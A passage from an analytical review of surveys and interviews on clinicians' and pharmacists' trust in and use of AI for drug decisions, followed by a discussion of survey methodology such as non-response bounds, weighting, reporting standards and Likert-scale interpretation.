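The Emory team also asked clinicians which uses of AI they wanted. Antibiotic selection came first with 41 votes, ahead of reading images with 37. The paper reports antibiotic selection's share of all 213 votes, 19.2 percent, but clinicians could vote for as many uses as they liked. If no one voted for the same use twice, about 72 percent of the clinicians wanted help selecting antibiotics.

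The interviews complicate this result. The researchers took five doctors and other prescribers through a case of septic shock. The group was sceptical about AI choosing antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, since doctors already have a protocol for that, but more open to its help with harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Clinicians may want the most help with difficult decisions and still trust AI least when a mistake could kill the patient. That would explain why trust fell with severity while interest rose with complexity, but five people are too few to establish it.

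The Saudi and Emory respondents were not rating a particular product, but a rare survey in Dutch family practices covered people who had used a specific program for choosing drugs. *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) studied an advisory tool for urinary tract infections. A doctor or assistant entered the patient's characteristics, and the program drew a bar chart of the expected outcome with each treatment, calculated from similar patients in a database of 122,203 infections. It also showed the relevant part of the national guideline.

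After four months, the team invited all 263 people who had access to the program to fill in a questionnaire, and 36 doctors and 31 assistants did. Of the 62 who rated the statement "I trusted the outputs provided by the system", 42 (68 percent) agreed. But only 27 of 59 (46 percent) intended to use the program in future, even if it covered the most common diagnoses. Many commented that the program took too much time, partly because they had to enter each patient's details by hand. These comments suggest that trust was not the main obstacle.

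Users' trust in the program did not come from seeing better results. Two-thirds neither agreed nor disagreed that it had improved patient outcomes, although a companion study had linked it to more successful treatment. Their uncertainty is understandable, because a doctor whose patient recovers cannot tell whether another antibiotic would have worked as well. Herter and colleagues were uneasy that users trusted the program without asking about its mathematics or its maker's interests.

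The Dutch questionnaire also dates from 2018, eight years before the paper appeared. It provides good evidence about trust in a simple program that displays its data, but little about trust in chatbots, which work very differently.

### Physicians' use of AI from 2023 to 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed US physicians about AI in three waves, most recently from 15 January to 2 February 2026. In that wave, 1,342 physicians marked which of 17 listed applications they "currently incorporate" into their practice.

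| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least one listed application | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which applications their practice offers | Not separated | 18% | 9% |
| Use none | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Say AI gives an advantage in caring for patients | 65% | 69% | 76% |

The share of physicians who use AI has nearly doubled since 2023, even excluding the unsure physicians whom the AMA counts in its figure of over 80 percent. But the survey's list of applications also grew from 15 to 17, so physicians had two more ways to be counted as users.

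The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports a rise in both use and confidence, but opinions changed much less than use. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of physicians who used AI rose by 24 percentage points, while the share who saw an advantage for patients rose by only 7. In 2024, far more physicians saw an advantage than used AI, but by 2026 the two groups were almost the same size. The growth in use seems to come more from doctors who already favoured the tools than from sceptics changing their minds.

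Physicians may also be less worried about losing their own skills than the AMA's 88 percent, discussed earlier, makes it appear. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*, a news report on the same survey, only 28 percent were personally concerned. Many may be thinking of their trainees.

The AMA figures provide little information about drug recommendations. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39 percent of doctors used AI for in 2026, up from 13 percent in 2024. A doctor who reads an AI summary of blood-pressure guidelines and then prescribes amlodipine counts as a user, even though the AI never processed the patient's record. Use of AI for help with diagnosis rose only from 12 to 17 percent, and the seven applications the AMA charts do not include choosing a drug.

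The other frequent surveys come from Doximity, an online professional network for US clinicians. It surveyed 3,151 physicians in two periods, March to April 2025 and November 2025 to January 2026. Across both periods, 54 percent used AI in their practice. The share rose from 47 percent in April 2025 to 63 percent in January 2026, according to TechTarget.

Doximity's 63 percent is nine points below the AMA's figure for almost the same month. The surveys reached different physicians, and some may have counted an application such as translation as AI only because the AMA listed it. Doximity also advertises that 94 percent of physicians use AI "or are interested in doing so", but about a third of that group seems to have been interested without using it.

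Later Doximity surveys point to more frequent use of AI. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that more than 65 percent of physicians used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that by 12 November more than half used it daily, compared with 37 percent across the two earlier periods. Physicians were also using AI more for clinical questions, such as searching the medical literature, but still worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees.

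Doximity has a commercial interest in these results, since evidence of widespread use helps advertise its products. The company sells a suite of AI tools to hospitals and has launched a product called DoseCheck (Landi, 2026, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*). However, the AMA found similar growth, so Doximity is not the only source of evidence for the upward trend.

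### Changed opinions and changed tools

Doctors' trust in chatbots, or their use of them, can rise without doctors becoming less demanding. Suppose a doctor asked a chatbot for a starting dose of amlodipine in 2023 and got a wrong answer, then asked again in 2026 and got a correct one with a link to a guideline. The doctor now trusts chatbots more but is applying the same standard. Another doctor may trust chatbots more only because everyone in the department has started using them. Both would add to the same trend, but only the first doctor trusts chatbots more because the advice improved.

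What physicians mean by "AI" has probably changed too. A physician who pictured an experimental diagnosis program in 2023 may now picture the software that writes up each visit. That physician's rating of "AI" could rise even if their opinion of each product stayed the same.

Researchers could separate these influences by saving a set of answers from an older tool and asking doctors to rate them again each year, unlabeled and mixed with answers from current tools. If ratings of the saved answers went up, doctors would have become more lenient. If those ratings stayed the same while ratings of new answers went up, doctors would consider the newer tools better. The AMA and Doximity surveys include no such comparison.

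### Which pharmacist surveys are about drugs

Pharmacists are a natural group to ask about drug recommendations, since checking doses and interactions is much of their job. But most surveys of pharmacists cover AI in pharmacy generally, including stock control, insurance claims and record-keeping. The survey of Chinese hospital pharmacists discussed earlier is an exception because it covered only software for drug decisions.

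Five other surveys contain at least one relevant item. Li and colleagues surveyed pharmacists in Indiana, Illinois and Michigan who supervise students. Chang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Malaysian Pharmacists Regarding AI Adoption*, recruited pharmacists mainly through messaging groups and social media. Shabana, Alsaad and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes, Willingness, and Barriers Among Hospital Pharmacists Toward Artificial Intelligence Integration*, surveyed pharmacists at three hospitals in Qatar. Khaled, Almaghaslah and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the future*, surveyed community pharmacists in Aseer, in southern Saudi Arabia, and analysed only responses from those who had heard of AI. Said, Al-Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, surveyed hospital and community pharmacists in the United Arab Emirates.

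| Survey | Pharmacists and dates | Item closest to a drug decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, US Midwest | 194, February to April 2024 | Likelihood of basing a patient-care recommendation on a chatbot's information | 75.3% unlikely |
| Chang and colleagues, Malaysia | 407, October 2025 to February 2026 | How often they use AI for drug information, interaction checks, counselling and drug-therapy support | 54.3% rated "poor" |
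| Shabana and colleagues, Qatar | 93, July to September 2024 | Willingness to apply AI to evaluating treatment options | 74.2% agree |
| Khaled and colleagues, Saudi Arabia | 95, November 2023 to March 2024 | Preference for using AI to evaluate treatment options | 68.4% agree |
| Said and colleagues, UAE | 340, January to May 2024 | "AI reduces medication errors" | Average 3.3 out of 5 |

The US and Qatari surveys asked about different things, which may explain why three-quarters of pharmacists were against in the first and three-quarters were in favour in the second. Li and colleagues named ChatGPT as their example and asked what pharmacists would do with its information. Shabana and colleagues defined AI as any digital tool that uses machine learning or automated decision support, which could include an ordinary interaction checker. They asked about applying AI to a task, without saying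 who would make the final recommendation. A pharmacist who uses an interaction checker every day but would never ask ChatGPT about a patient could have given the majority answer in both surveys.

Of the 194 pharmacists in Li and colleagues' study, 46.4 percent would recommend chatbots to other pharmacists for summarising information. The abstract presents this figure as a measure of common use in practice, but only 59 of the pharmacists had ever used a chatbot, and 31 had used one to summarise information. Similarly, 63 recommended chatbots for looking up information about diseases, but only 14 had used them for this purpose.

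In Chang and colleagues' survey of pharmacists in Malaysia, 64.6 percent had positive attitudes towards AI, but 54.3 percent had "poor" AI use, meaning they used it less often than "sometimes" on average. That label is harsh for a pharmacist who checks interactions in a reliable database instead. The usage score also includes how often pharmacists encounter AI errors, which is an odd measure of use. Unless the team reversed that item, pharmacists who saw more errors scored higher for good practice.

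### How accurate clinicians think AI is

These researchers all asked clinicians to rate general statements about accuracy, not to estimate how often a tool gives the right drug or dose. In Qatar, 76.3 percent of pharmacists agreed that AI "can help reduce medication errors", and the average score was 3.9 out of 5. In the UAE, the statement was that AI reduces medication errors, and the average was 3.3. The gap may reflect real differences between the two groups, but the wording may also contribute, because it is easier to agree that a tool can help reduce errors than that it does reduce them.

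A statement that AI can be wrong can be just as easy to accept. Pharmacists in the UAE rated "AI may generate inaccurate responses" 3.9 on average. Any tool may be wrong occasionally, so someone who expects one error in 10,000 answers and someone who expects one in three should both agree with the statement.

In Aseer, 71.6 percent of pharmacists said that AI will reduce errors in medical practice. The question was yes-or-no, so pharmacists who had no opinion still had to choose one of the two answers. The Emory clinicians could choose a neutral answer, and only 47 percent agreed that AI provides reliable insights. This statement had the lowest average rating of the eight they rated.

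Venkatesan, Asiri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 333 pharmacy students and graduates in Saudi Arabia in late 2024 for *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of pharmacy students and graduates regarding artificial intelligence*. They deliberately treated items on accuracy, reliability and safety as measures of belief rather than knowledge. In the survey, 68.4 percent of respondents thought that AI can improve clinical decisions. As the team recognises, such answers show how respondents judge AI, and those judgements could all be wrong.

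Clinicians' reports of AI errors are hard to interpret, though they may seem more objective than trust ratings. In Malaysia, 50.9 percent of pharmacists surveyed said they had rarely or never encountered incorrect information from AI in their work. This could mean that the tools were accurate, that pharmacists hardly used them, or that they missed the errors. The last two explanations are plausible because over half had low usage scores and 48.4 percent failed a question on AI "hallucinations", which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Researchers would need to check a sample of the answers pharmacists received to find out which explanation is right.

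Of the 93 pharmacists surveyed in Qatar, 43 (46.2 percent) agreed that "AI always makes the best choice since it never gets tired". But 68 agreed that AI requires human supervision, so at least 18 agreed with both statements. The first result is therefore hard to take at face value, because a tool that always makes the best choice would not need supervision. Some pharmacists may have been agreeing only that software does not get tired, and others may have agreed out of habit.

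Doubts about accuracy do not necessarily keep physicians from using AI. Healthcare Dive reported that in Doximity's survey from early 2026, more than 70 percent of physicians named accuracy and reliability as a top barrier to adopting AI, although more than half already used it. Those who use it may choose tasks where mistakes are easy to spot, or they may check everything it produces.

### Supervision as a safeguard or a barrier

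Majorities in several surveys say that AI needs human oversight, but it is often unclear whether they welcome it. Shabana and colleagues listed "AI requires human supervision" among 13 possible barriers to using AI, and 73.1 percent of pharmacists agreed with it. Some may have agreed because they think supervision takes time and cancels out the benefit of the software, and would like less of it. Others may have agreed simply because the statement is true, and might be glad of the supervision or even insist on more.

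Alhazmi's figure of 63.7 percent for Saudi physicians concerns whether AI will *always* need oversight, which is a prediction about technology. A physician who expects AI to be safe on its own by 2050 could disagree and still want to approve every amlodipine prescription today.

The AMA's 2026 survey covered oversight at an earlier stage: 85 percent of physicians wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, adopting AI in their practice. Helping to choose which program a hospital buys is separate from reviewing the program's recommendations, and a doctor may do only one of them.

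A hospital cannot learn from any of these questions how much checking clinicians want for a given drug. The two prescribing surveys come closer to showing this because they specify whether a clinician has to approve the prescription.

### Conditions that clinicians in Jordan attach to trust

Interviews can show what respondents mean by a survey answer such as "somewhat". Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. Nearly all described what would have to be true before they relied on AI, rather than simply trusting or distrusting it.

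One condition for trust was evidence from local patients. A senior cardiologist wanted proof that a tool worked safely in their own hospital. An infectious disease specialist explained that this matters for antibiotics because bacteria in Jordan are resistant to different drugs than bacteria in the United States, so a program trained on American prescriptions could recommend an antibiotic that no longer works in Jordan. A doctor with this concern might trust a program in one country but not in another.

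One pharmacist said that many patients in Jordan take herbal remedies but do not mention them, because they do not think of them as medicine. Without a record of the remedy, a program cannot warn about its interaction with a prescribed drug, and a doctor who sees no warning may conclude that the combination is safe. Another pharmacist said that AI tools tested on Western patients often estimate kidney function incorrectly in elderly Jordanians, which can lead to the wrong dose.

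For some nurses, the hospital's approval mattered more than the evidence. A senior oncology nurse said they could not evaluate an algorithm independently and would trust one that the hospital had verified. A nurse's answer to a trust question may therefore be a judgement of the hospital's management rather than of the tool.

Accountability was a third major condition. Participants did not know who would be responsible if they followed an AI's advice and the patient came to harm, and none knew of a Jordanian law that settled it. The cardiologist pointed out that a doctor who follows wrong advice is still the professional in charge, but one who overrides the AI will be asked why if the patient does badly. Several participants said they would fall back on conventional practice until the rules were clear, so better software alone would not persuade them.

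Seventeen of the 22 worried about confidently worded AI errors. A surgeon observed that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually noticeable, for example from a skipped examination or an uncertain voice. An AI's wrong answers may sound just like its right ones, and an inexperienced doctor may not dare to question them. But a second-year emergency physician found the idea of AI advice reassuring, like having "a silent supervisor", so the people most attracted to the advice may be the least able to catch its errors.

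Participants were much more comfortable with AI that flags a concern than with AI that chooses a treatment. "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it," one said. A senior clinical pharmacist welcomed software that points out a possible interaction, but wanted a pharmacist to decide whether to stop a drug, replace it, lower the dose or accept the risk. By this standard, software could warn that amlodipine interacts with simvastatin but should not change the prescription itself.

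A family doctor with little experience of digital systems could not say whether to trust AI, having never seen it in a clinic: "I do not know what I would be trusting." On a five-point scale, this doctor would probably have ticked the middle option, giving the same answer as a colleague who knew several tools well and had mixed feelings about them.

These interviews show which conditions exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose participants for variety. Many participants were discussing tools they expected to see rather than ones they used. Most of the team's expertise was in pharmacy and health informatics, and interviewers asked follow-up questions about prescribing whenever drugs came up, which may have made medication safety more prominent. The team acknowledges this and checked that people other than pharmacists had raised the same concerns.

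### What recurs across the surveys and what does not

Support tends to fall as AI gets closer to making the decision. In the Qatari survey, 74.2 percent of pharmacists were willing to use AI to evaluate treatment options, but 59.1 percent were willing to let it guide treatment decisions. The Jordanian interviews and the US prescribing survey suggest the same pattern. This pattern is more convincing than any single percentage because it appears in different countries and with different methods.

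Many respondents in the Saudi and Malaysian surveys viewed AI favourably but made little use of it. Among US physicians, this gap between attitudes and use had nearly closed by early 2026, when almost as many used AI as saw an advantage in it. Their most common uses are summaries and paperwork, however, so the gap could remain for drug recommendations.

Concern about the law varies widely between surveys. In Qatar, 55.9 percent of pharmacists saw legal action as a barrier, and nearly half of the physicians in Doximity's survey cited legal and regulatory uncertainty. In the UAE, lack of legal regulation averaged 3.3 out of 5, the second lowest of 18 concerns. Differences in the questions may explain some of this variation, since a pharmacist can fear a lawsuit over a wrong dose even where there are plenty of regulations.

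The survey results are also mixed on whether familiarity with AI makes people more favourable towards it. In the UAE, pharmacists who felt most confident that they understood AI saw more benefits than those who felt least confident (4.0 against 3.4 out of 5) and had fewer concerns (3.5 against 4.2). But the pharmacists rated their own understanding, and enthusiasts may overrate theirs. In the US Midwest, 81 percent of pharmacists who had used a chatbot were unlikely to base a patient-care recommendation on one, compared with 73 percent of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. At Emory, experience with AI had no detectable link to trust for stable patients, although a link could easily go undetected in a sample of 57.

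Attitudes don't vary consistently with seniority either. The Malaysian and Qatari teams found no significant link between years of experience and attitudes. In the UAE, pharmacists with up to five years of experience saw more benefits than those with over ten, but also had more concerns. Among US physicians, 35 percent of those early in their careers worried about losing skills, compared with 28 percent overall. Younger clinicians may both expect more from AI and face more risk from it, since they will work with it for decades and have had less time to learn to manage without it.

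## Who answers these surveys and who is missing

Clinicians' opinions of AI vary with their age, job and experience, so a survey's result depends partly on who fills it in. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026), from the company behind a drug-reference app, 82 percent of 519 clinicians cited lack of trust in AI as a problem. Among those who used AI at work, about 70 percent of the sample, the figure was 89 percent, which implies about 66 percent among non-users. If users had made up only 40 percent of the sample and the rates within each group had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 75 percent.

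### How people go missing

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 doctors wants to know how many of them trust a program that suggests doses of amlodipine. Its email list leaves out 100 temporary doctors (a coverage gap). Of the 900 doctors who receive the survey, 700 ignore it (non-response) and 40 start but don't finish (drop-out). The researchers then delete 20 finished questionnaires that look careless (exclusion). If 98 of the remaining 140 doctors trust the program, the researchers report 70 percent trust, although those 98 are less than a tenth of the hospital's doctors.

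The 860 missing doctors distort the result only if their opinions differ from those of the doctors who answered. The error is the share of doctors who are missing multiplied by the difference in trust between the two groups. If 70 percent of the doctors who answered trust the program but only 50 percent of the missing doctors do, the error is 0.86 × 20, or about 17 points, and the true figure is about 53 percent.

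A survey with a low response rate can have a large error, but it doesn't necessarily have one. *Getting physicians to open the survey*, a US experiment with survey envelopes, notes mounting evidence that response rates and non-response bias are not linearly related.

### How many physicians respond

Surveys of physicians often have low response rates. Weaver, Beebe and Rockwood surveyed a random sample from Minnesota's list of licensed physicians and got answers from 18.6 percent (*The impact of survey mode on the response rate in a survey*, 2019). *Status of Pulmonary Metastasectomy After PuLMiCC Trial*, a survey about lung surgery, reached about 2,900 physicians, of whom 165 responded (5.7 percent) and 106 answered every question. It cites rates of 5 to 20 percent in several other surveys of medical professionals. The survey of US pharmacists who supervise students, discussed earlier, had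 a response rate of about 10 percent.

The response rate also depends on who counts as invited. In *United States Physician Preferences Regarding Healthcare Financing Options*, 248 of 2,225 physicians responded, or 11.1 percent. Leaving out physicians whose addresses were wrong or impossible to verify raises the rate to 26.7 percent.

Researchers can compare responders with non-responders on anything that a register records, and the differences are often small. For *Delayed antibiotic prescription for upper respiratory tract infections in children*, 574 of 1,180 physicians in and around Copenhagen responded. The team found no evidence that responders differed from non-responders in sex, location, training status or the level of antibiotic use in their municipality. In the Dutch panel surveyed for *Physicians' norms and attitudes towards substance use in colleague physicians*, 50 percent of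 women and 44 percent of men responded, and responders were about a year older on average.

Registers don't record interest in the topic, which probably matters more for AI. *Case management training needs to support vocational rehabilitation for case managers* cites several earlier studies in which family doctors who did not respond tended to be older and less interested in the subject. It also cites a survey with a response rate of 86.7 percent in which responders and non-responders still differed on every demographic measure.

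*Smartphone Use and Security Challenges in Hospitals*, a German survey, offers a more reassuring argument that physicians resemble one another more than members of the public do, so it matters less which of them respond. That may hold for smartphones, but it is less convincing for AI prescribing, because some clinicians see no role for AI at all and others would let it renew prescriptions on its own.

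### Five ways of finding clinicians

Surveys of clinicians' views on AI differ in which of these losses is likely to be the largest.

The American Medical Association (AMA) used its Physician Professional Data file, a national register, for the 2024 wave of its survey, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2025). The file includes physicians who are not AMA members, so few physicians were out of the survey's reach. The 2026 report does not state where the names came from or how many physicians the AMA invited.

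Drop-out also affects the American Medical Association's 2026 figures. Earlier waves counted only people who finished the survey, but the 2026 wave included some who answered only part of it. Of 1,692 participants, 1,342 answered the question about using AI and 1,163 answered the one about losing skills. Among those 1,342, 72 percent said they use AI. If all participants saw the question, the share of them who use AI could be anywhere from 57 to 78 percent. Even 57 percent is well above the 48 percent reported for 2024, so drop-out in 2026 cannot explain the whole increase.

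Doximity surveyed its members, who include over 85 percent of US physicians, but the 3,151 respondents came from only 15 specialties. These did not include emergency medicine, anaesthesiology or general surgery, whose doctors give powerful drugs under time pressure. Doximity warns that its findings may not apply to physicians in general, and it gives no response rate.

epocrates discloses even less. Its article does not explain how the company found the 519 clinicians, when it surveyed them or how many declined.

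LaRocco and colleagues distributed the US prescribing survey through email lists at several institutions, but most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. Doctors there share an employer, its software and its rules on AI, so the 136 respondents vary less than 136 doctors from across the country would. About a quarter of the respondents had prescribed for more than 20 years, whereas half of the AMA's respondents had practised for at least 20.

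LaRocco and colleagues suspect that opponents of AI prescribing were keener to respond. If non-supporters were twice as likely to respond as supporters, the 23.5 percent support for low-risk refills would correspond to about 38 percent among the people invited, but the 5 percent support for new prescriptions would correspond to only about 10 percent. For the people invited to have been evenly split on new prescriptions, non-supporters would have to have been 19 times as likely to respond as supporters, which is hard to believe.

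In the Chinese survey, the research team picked well-known large hospitals, which invited smaller partner hospitals with many patients. Each hospital's administration chose which internists and surgeons to invite, with instructions to balance specialties and ranks. An administration that wanted to look modern could have invited its AI enthusiasts and still followed those instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this a stratified sample, meaning that they divided the population into groups and recruited from each, but the administrations did not choose people at random within those groups.

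Three-quarters of the respondents worked at top-level hospitals, which handle 52 percent of China's hospital admissions. Community doctors, who probably renew many amlodipine prescriptions, made up 6.6 percent of respondents.

Other Chinese surveys of AI in medicine did not recruit through the administrations. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians* used stratified random sampling on Medlive, a professional platform that verifies physicians' names. This keeps managers from choosing who responds but misses doctors who do not use the platform. *Attitudes, Perceptions, and Factors Influencing the Adoption of AI in Health Care* circulated a QR code to a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to reach.

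### Sponsors and pressure to please

The sponsors' influence on the Doximity and epocrates surveys is easier to see in their choice of headline than in the answers. Doximity sells AI tools, and its 94 percent headline suits that business, while epocrates sells reference content and may benefit from the message that clinicians do not trust AI and want sources they can check. But the two surveys nearly agree where their questions are most alike. In Doximity's survey, 71 percent of physicians named accuracy and reliability as a concern, and in epocrates' survey about 75 percent of clinicians were concerned about accuracy.

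Respondents may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking, as the Chinese physicians may have done in their supervised sessions. Shen and colleagues stress in the survey's protocol that the research institute had no say over anyone's promotion or bonus, but the hospital administrations that chose the participants may well have had a say. No group answered in private for comparison, so it is unknown whether the setting raised the results, or by how much.

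Anonymity reduces this pressure, but protecting it can mean collecting less demographic data. LaRocco and colleagues left out questions about age and sex, partly because the answers could identify people in a small sample of employees. As a result, nobody can check whether their respondents match US prescribers in age or sex.

### Bounds for the Chinese survey

Zhang and colleagues report the losses after the survey began in unusual detail, so readers can calculate how much those losses could affect the results. Of the 3,493 physicians who started, 271 did not finish. The team then removed 278 who had finished in under three minutes, or less than six seconds per question, and 236 who failed other checks. That left 2,708, of whom 2,117 expected to be ready to use drug-prescribing AI within five years.

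The result for everyone who started depends on the other 785:

| Share of the 785 who would be ready within five years | Share of all 3,493 |
|---|---|
| None | 60.6% |
| Half | 71.8% |
| The same as among those analysed | 78.2% |
| All | 83.1% |

The extremes are unlikely, but Zhang and colleagues consider it plausible that the physicians they lost were less enthusiastic about AI, which would put the true figure below 78.2 percent. It would fall below 70 percent only if fewer than 42 percent of the missing physicians expected to be ready. Even if none of them did, the overall figure would still be a majority.

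The team could narrow this range without collecting new data. The survey website required an answer to every question before it accepted a questionnaire, so they have the forecasts of the 514 people they removed. Some of those answers may be random clicks, but publishing the result with and without them would show whether excluding them mattered. Only the forecasts of the 271 people who never finished would remain unknown, and these could shift the result by less than eight points in total.

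These bounds cover only physicians who started the survey. Others declined their hospital's invitation or never received one, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many physicians the hospitals invited. If receptive physicians were twice as likely to take part as the rest, the 78.2 percent of participants who were receptive would correspond to about 64 percent of all eligible physicians. If they were about 3.6 times as likely, it would correspond to 50 percent.

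### Physicians who expected to be ready before their hospital

One of the checks mentioned above removed anyone who gave an earlier date for their own readiness than for their hospital's. Those answers are inconsistent because the hospital question was about at least one physician there, possibly the respondent. A physician who expects to be ready next year cannot consistently answer that nobody at the hospital will be ready for ten years, even if most colleagues will take longer.

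Some physicians may have overlooked that wording, however. A doctor at a community clinic with old computers might be ready next year but expect the clinic to need a decade, and the team would have deleted this sincere answer as careless.

The rule is more likely to have lowered the headline figure than raised it. Each question had six options, from "up to 1 year" to "never", so 15 combinations break the rule by putting the physician's own date first. In 12 of them, the physician expects to be ready within five years, and in none does the physician expect never to be ready.

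Excluding these respondents cannot have lowered the receptive share by much. The paper does not report how many of the 236 failed this check rather than the others, which caught implausible patient numbers, claims to have begun practising before the age of 21, and contradictory answers about experience with AI. Restoring all 236 would raise the share from 78.2 to 79.9 percent if all of them were receptive, and lower it to 71.9 percent if none were.

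The timing of the decision is a weaker point. The protocol included a plan to exclude questionnaires completed too quickly, but it set no time limit and did not list the other checks as grounds for exclusion. Researchers who choose such rules after seeing the answers can, even unintentionally, favour their hypothesis. There is no sign that this happened here, but a full list of rules in the protocol would have settled the question.

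### Thirteen missing answers in the DR. INFO pilot

Drop-out can completely change the result of a small study. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that searches medical literature and answers clinicians' questions with citations. Twenty-five physicians and four medical students in Portugal used it on five working days in October 2025. Treatment advice was the most common use, recorded in 47 of 90 diary entries, and 36 entries mentioned medication details.

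At the end, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the assistant to a colleague. The team turned the ratings into a net promoter score, a common measure of customer satisfaction. People who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", those who answer 7 or 8 are "passives", and those who answer 6 or below are "detractors". The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

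Only 16 of the 29 participants answered. Thirteen were promoters and three were passives, which gives a score of 81.2. The other 13 could have moved it almost anywhere from zero upwards:

| Assumption about the 13 who did not answer | Net promoter score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 81.2 |
| All promoters | 89.7 |
| All passives (neutral) | 44.8 |
| All detractors | 0.0 |

Corga da Silva and colleagues, to their credit, calculated most of these scenarios themselves. But their abstract gives 44.8 as the result under "conservative" assumptions and leaves the zero to the body of the paper. Treating every missing person as neutral is a moderate assumption, since people who dislike a product may also be less willing to complete its final questionnaire.

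The daily diaries contain some evidence about the missing 13. Before they stopped, they rated the time they saved at 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.40 among those who finished, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their ratings were about twice as spread out, which suggests that a few were much less happy than the average implies. The number of diaries fell from 27 on the first day to 12 on the fifth, and the ratings were much less spread out on the last two days than on the first three, as they would be if the least satisfied users had stopped writing.

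Other features of the pilot favour high scores. All nine authors work for the company that makes the assistant, and participants signed most of their diary entries. Nearly all participants who described their habits already used a decision-support tool at least several times a week. Physicians who avoid such tools might have rated this one quite differently.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

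Weighting gives more influence to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If women make up half of a profession but a quarter of the respondents, each woman's answer counts twice and each man's counts as two-thirds of an answer, so that the weighted sample has the same balance of men and women as the profession.

The correction is often small. In Doximity's survey, 57 percent of men and 49 percent of women used AI, and the overall figure was 54 percent. Giving men and women equal influence would lower it to 53 percent. In the Chinese survey, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method to sort physicians into two groups and called the more favourable one "optimists". They made up 50.1 percent of respondents. Weighting the three levels of hospital by their share of admissions would change this to 49.6 percent, because the proportion of optimists was similar at every level. (The number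 of physicians at each level would be a better basis for the weights than admissions.)

Weighting can't correct for a group with no respondents, such as the emergency physicians missing from Doximity's survey. It can increase a small group's share of the results, but it also magnifies any unusual opinions in that group. If community doctors should make up a third of the Chinese sample instead of 6.6 percent, each of the 178 who answered would count about five times.

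Weighting also fails when the people who answer differ from others *in the same group*. Suppose the only young surgeons who answer a survey are those who like AI. Giving young surgeons more weight then makes the results look even more enthusiastic. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how interested in AI the whole profession is, which no register records. Surveys that rely on volunteers often have no information about the people who did not take part, so the size of the bias is impossible to assess. *Differences between doctors of medicine and dental medicine in the perception* reports this limitation for its own sample.

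A better remedy is to contact a random sample of non-responders and ask them one question. If a hospital phones 100 of the doctors who ignored its amlodipine survey and 80 answer, it learns more about the missing opinions than it could from any weighting of the original answers.

### What a survey report should disclose

Two widely used sets of standards cover most of these problems. One is CHERRIES, the Checklist for Reporting Results of Internet E-Surveys, a 2004 checklist for online health surveys. Researchers who follow it should describe how they contacted people, whether anyone could open the survey or only those invited, and what incentives they offered. They should also report how many people saw the survey, agreed to take part and finished, how they handled incomplete or suspiciously fast questionnaires, and whether they weighted the answers.

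The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has disclosure rules for polls in general, which require reporting the sponsor, exact question wording, population, sample source, dates and weighting method. AAPOR also publishes standard formulas for response rates, so that a team choosing between 11.1 and 26.7 percent cannot report the higher figure without explanation. For volunteers from an opt-in panel, it recommends the term "participation rate", because a response rate implies a sample drawn from a known population.

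The table applies the most basic of these requirements to the surveys in this section.

| Survey | Source of participants | Number invited | Number who began | Number analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Staff chosen by 76 hospitals | Not stated | 3,493 | 2,708 |
| LaRocco and colleagues | Email lists, mostly one hospital system | Not stated | Not stated | 136 |
| American Medical Association, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 1,692, depending on the question |
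| Doximity | Its own members | Not stated | Not stated | 3,151 |
| epocrates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 519 |
| Corga da Silva and colleagues | Volunteers at Portuguese institutions | Not stated | 29 | 16 for the final score |

None of the six surveys reports how many people received an invitation, so readers can't check a response rate for any of them. The number may be hard to establish for a survey sent through several mailing lists, but Doximity presumably knows how many of its members it contacted, and the 76 Chinese hospitals could probably still count the physicians they invited.

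## How Likert answers are turned into percentages, averages and groups

Researchers usually code the answers to a Likert item as numbers, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" and 5 for "strongly agree", and then report an average or a top-two-box percentage. Either figure can hide what respondents think. Suppose 100 doctors at each of three hospitals rate the statement "I would trust this program to renew amlodipine":

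| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Top-two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3.0 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 3.5 | 50% |

Hospitals A and B have the same average, although half the doctors at A strongly disagree and everyone at B is neutral. A and C have the same top-two-box percentage, although nobody at C disagrees. A manager who saw only the average or only the percentage could miss that the program would face strong opposition at A. The figure mentioned earlier, that 82.1 percent of Saudi physicians trusted AI, also combines strong and partial trust.

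### Unequal steps between options

An average also treats every step on the scale as the same size. A doctor might move from "neutral" to "agree" after one good week with a program, but save "strongly agree" for a program that has never made a mistake. For that doctor, the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is much larger than the step from "neutral" to "agree". Statisticians call such answers ordinal, meaning the options have a known order but unknown distances between them.

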